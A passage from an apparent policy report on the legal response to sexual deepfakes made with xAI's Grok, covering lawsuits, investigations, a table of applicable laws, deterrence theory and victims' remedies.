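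The reported rulings in the American cases have so far dealt mostly with procedure. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15 over sexual pictures of her, some of them based on childhood photos, according to *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). xAI sued her in return because its terms require users to bring disputes in Texas, Fortune (2026) reported. In July a judge refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas, according to *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026). A month later, xAI was asking a Texas court to let its own suit against her continue, while also using its terms against an alleged abuser.

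The class action that began with the woman in South Carolina has gone better for the plaintiffs. In September a judge declined to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Establishing where the case would proceed had taken eight months. Baltimore's suit moved from a city court to a federal one in May (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court*).

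Official investigations don't require a victim to pay for a lawyer. In addition to the investigations by privacy regulators in Canada, Britain and Ireland, the EU opened one into Grok on January 26, Japan announced one the same month, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began another. Prosecutors in Paris are also investigating, and The Next Web reported that Musk had declined to cooperate with them.

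### Which laws apply to whom

Laws against sexual deepfakes can apply to the people who make or share them, the platforms that carry them or the companies that supply the tools. A law against sharing doesn't cover a picture that its maker keeps, and the police still have to find the maker to enforce a law against making one.

| Who must obey | Law | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
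| People who share images | Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 | Not to share intimate images, real or fake, without consent, or threaten to | January 31, 2024 |
| People who publish images | US Take It Down Act | Not to publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, without consent | May 19, 2025 |
| People who make images | Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not to make a fake intimate image of an adult, or ask for one, without consent | February 2026 |
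| Platforms | US Take It Down Act | To remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request | May 19, 2026 |
| Makers and operators of tools | Minnesota's law on "nudification" | Not to let users expose intimate body parts that the original photo didn't show | August 1, 2026, but on hold since October 2 |

A 2024 EU directive also requires member states to make it a crime to produce and publish sexual deepfakes without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 14, 2027 to pass the necessary laws.

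The Take It Down Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so an ordinary bikini picture falls outside it. The British offences also cover pictures of someone wearing only underwear, which makes a bikini picture a borderline case. Much of what people did with Grok was therefore humiliating but not clearly a crime. Defenders of open tools who want to rely on the law must either accept this gap or support broader offences, which could criminalise people who meant no harm.

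Under the Take It Down Act's rule for platforms, a woman can get a picture removed once it is public without knowing who made it, provided she knows it exists. But the rule applies to services that carry what their users post, so it has little effect on an undressing site that sends each picture privately to the customer. It also doesn't remove copies people have already saved.

Laws that restrict the tools themselves are the closest to built-in limits. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. In December 2025 the government announced that it would also ban tools for undressing people in images. By July 2026 the EU had agreed its own ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to The Next Web.

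A ban on tools designed for abuse doesn't affect ordinary users, because they don't use such tools. Minnesota's law also covers general tools that merely allow the abuse. Companies risk fines of up to $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The law depends on what the picture shows and not on whether the person agreed, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), so it would seem to cover the nurse's leaflet picture of herself. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticised the law as too broad.

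xAI challenged it as a restriction on free speech. A district judge declined to suspend the law in September, partly because the company had waited too long, but an appeals court put it on hold a month later. That order doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI also told the appeals court that Grok has "rigorous protections" against undressing real people. If that is true, the law would demand little that the company doesn't already do.

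### Whether the threat deters

In the simplest model of deterrence, a person who weighs things up will hold back when

q × L > g

where q is the chance of punishment as he sees it, L is how bad the punishment would be for him, and g is what he hopes to get from the picture. Even if q were only 1 in 300, a prison sentence might easily be more than 300 times as bad as missing a moment's amusement. On paper, then, a rarely enforced law could deter most casual abusers.

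The criminologist Daniel Nagin's research review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence. Longer sentences therefore can't make up for a failure to find offenders. And someone who is showing off or thinks he is joking may assume he won't get caught, or never think about the risk at all.

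Experience with Grok is evidence against relying on punishment alone, but it is not conclusive. When the craze began in December 2025, the American ban on publishing had been in force for seven months and the British ban on sharing for almost two years. Neither ban prevented a flood of sexualised pictures. But many of those pictures were probably legal, so the laws may have deterred people from asking for worse.

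The best evidence that a threat can deter people comes from Australian trials with decoy websites, where fewer men continued after seeing a warning, for instance that the police might trace them. The warning reached them at the moment of decision, which a statute can't do. An image generator could show one too, but then the threat would depend on a feature of the tool. Nobody seems to have measured how far arrests or new laws, without such a feature, reduce the number of people who make fake nudes.

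Anonymous offenders are the least likely to be punished. Harwood allegedly used false names, and people who run a model on their own computers don't need an account. Offenders in other countries are also harder to pursue. When the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2026) sued xAI in Amsterdam, it had to have its papers translated and sent to California under an international convention. It could do this because xAI is a company with a known address, which an anonymous user in an unknown country doesn't have.

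Under-age offenders are often easy to find but hard to punish. South Korea's police reported catching 682 suspects in sexual deepfake cases in 2024. Of these, 548 were teenagers and 104 were under 14, too young for criminal punishment there. Determined police can therefore identify hundreds of offenders, many of whom presumably knew their victims, but the threat of prison is poorly suited to the people who commit much of this abuse. Most people wouldn't want to send a 13-year-old to prison for making a deepfake on a dare, and a school can hardly undo the harm to the girl in his class.

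Companies are easier to deter than users. They are few, have addresses and money, and employ lawyers to estimate q and L. If xAI expects to pay damages for every fake nude, it will build filters to block such images. Punishing companies after the fact would therefore lead to limits in the tool, and could also lead to the excessive refusals that defenders of open tools fear. Deterrence works less well against the operators of undressing sites, who often hide, but legal action can still have some effect. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten sites had gone offline or blocked visitors from California.

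### What victims can recover

Some victims learn about the pictures only from the police. Spider's Web's *Musk ma poważny problem. Grok przerabiał zdjęcia, posypały się pozwy* (2026) describes an 18-year-old woman who learned from an investigator that someone had made sexual material from her school graduation photo, taken when she was 14. A friend's adult brother had allegedly used Grok to make the material, which then spread online. Nobody can establish how many people have it, so even if a court convicted him, she would not know who had seen it.

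In Jane Doe 4's case, the police did find the man. He died two days after they searched his devices and charged him, so no criminal court will decide whether he was guilty. According to the complaint, he had already traded the pictures with other people. Her claim against xAI may now be her best chance of compensation, and it will succeed only if the court accepts that the tool's maker shares responsibility.

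Suing a user is often pointless when the user is a teenager or has no money. In January 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Defiance Act, which would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes. The bill would help most when the victim knows who made the picture and that person can pay. A plaintiff may also fear publicity. xAI tried to make the women in the California class action reveal their names, but the judge found their fear of retaliation reasonable and refused, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

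If xAI won its claim against Harwood for the cost of future lawsuits, the money would go to the company. His alleged victims could still benefit, because they could collect from a rich company and let it try to recover the money from him. But they would first have to prove that xAI was liable to them, and xAI denies liability when other victims sue it.

Punishment is most useful where a filter cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A man's request for a swimsuit picture of his colleague can look the same as a woman's request to see herself in a red swimsuit. If he passes the picture round the office with a cruel caption, there are witnesses and his purpose is clear. His employer can dismiss him, and a court may be able to punish him for harassment, without the tool having to refuse the woman. Punishment also works against a driver who sends an insurer a generated picture of a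 dented car, because the insurer knows the driver's name, has a reason to investigate and can refuse to pay.
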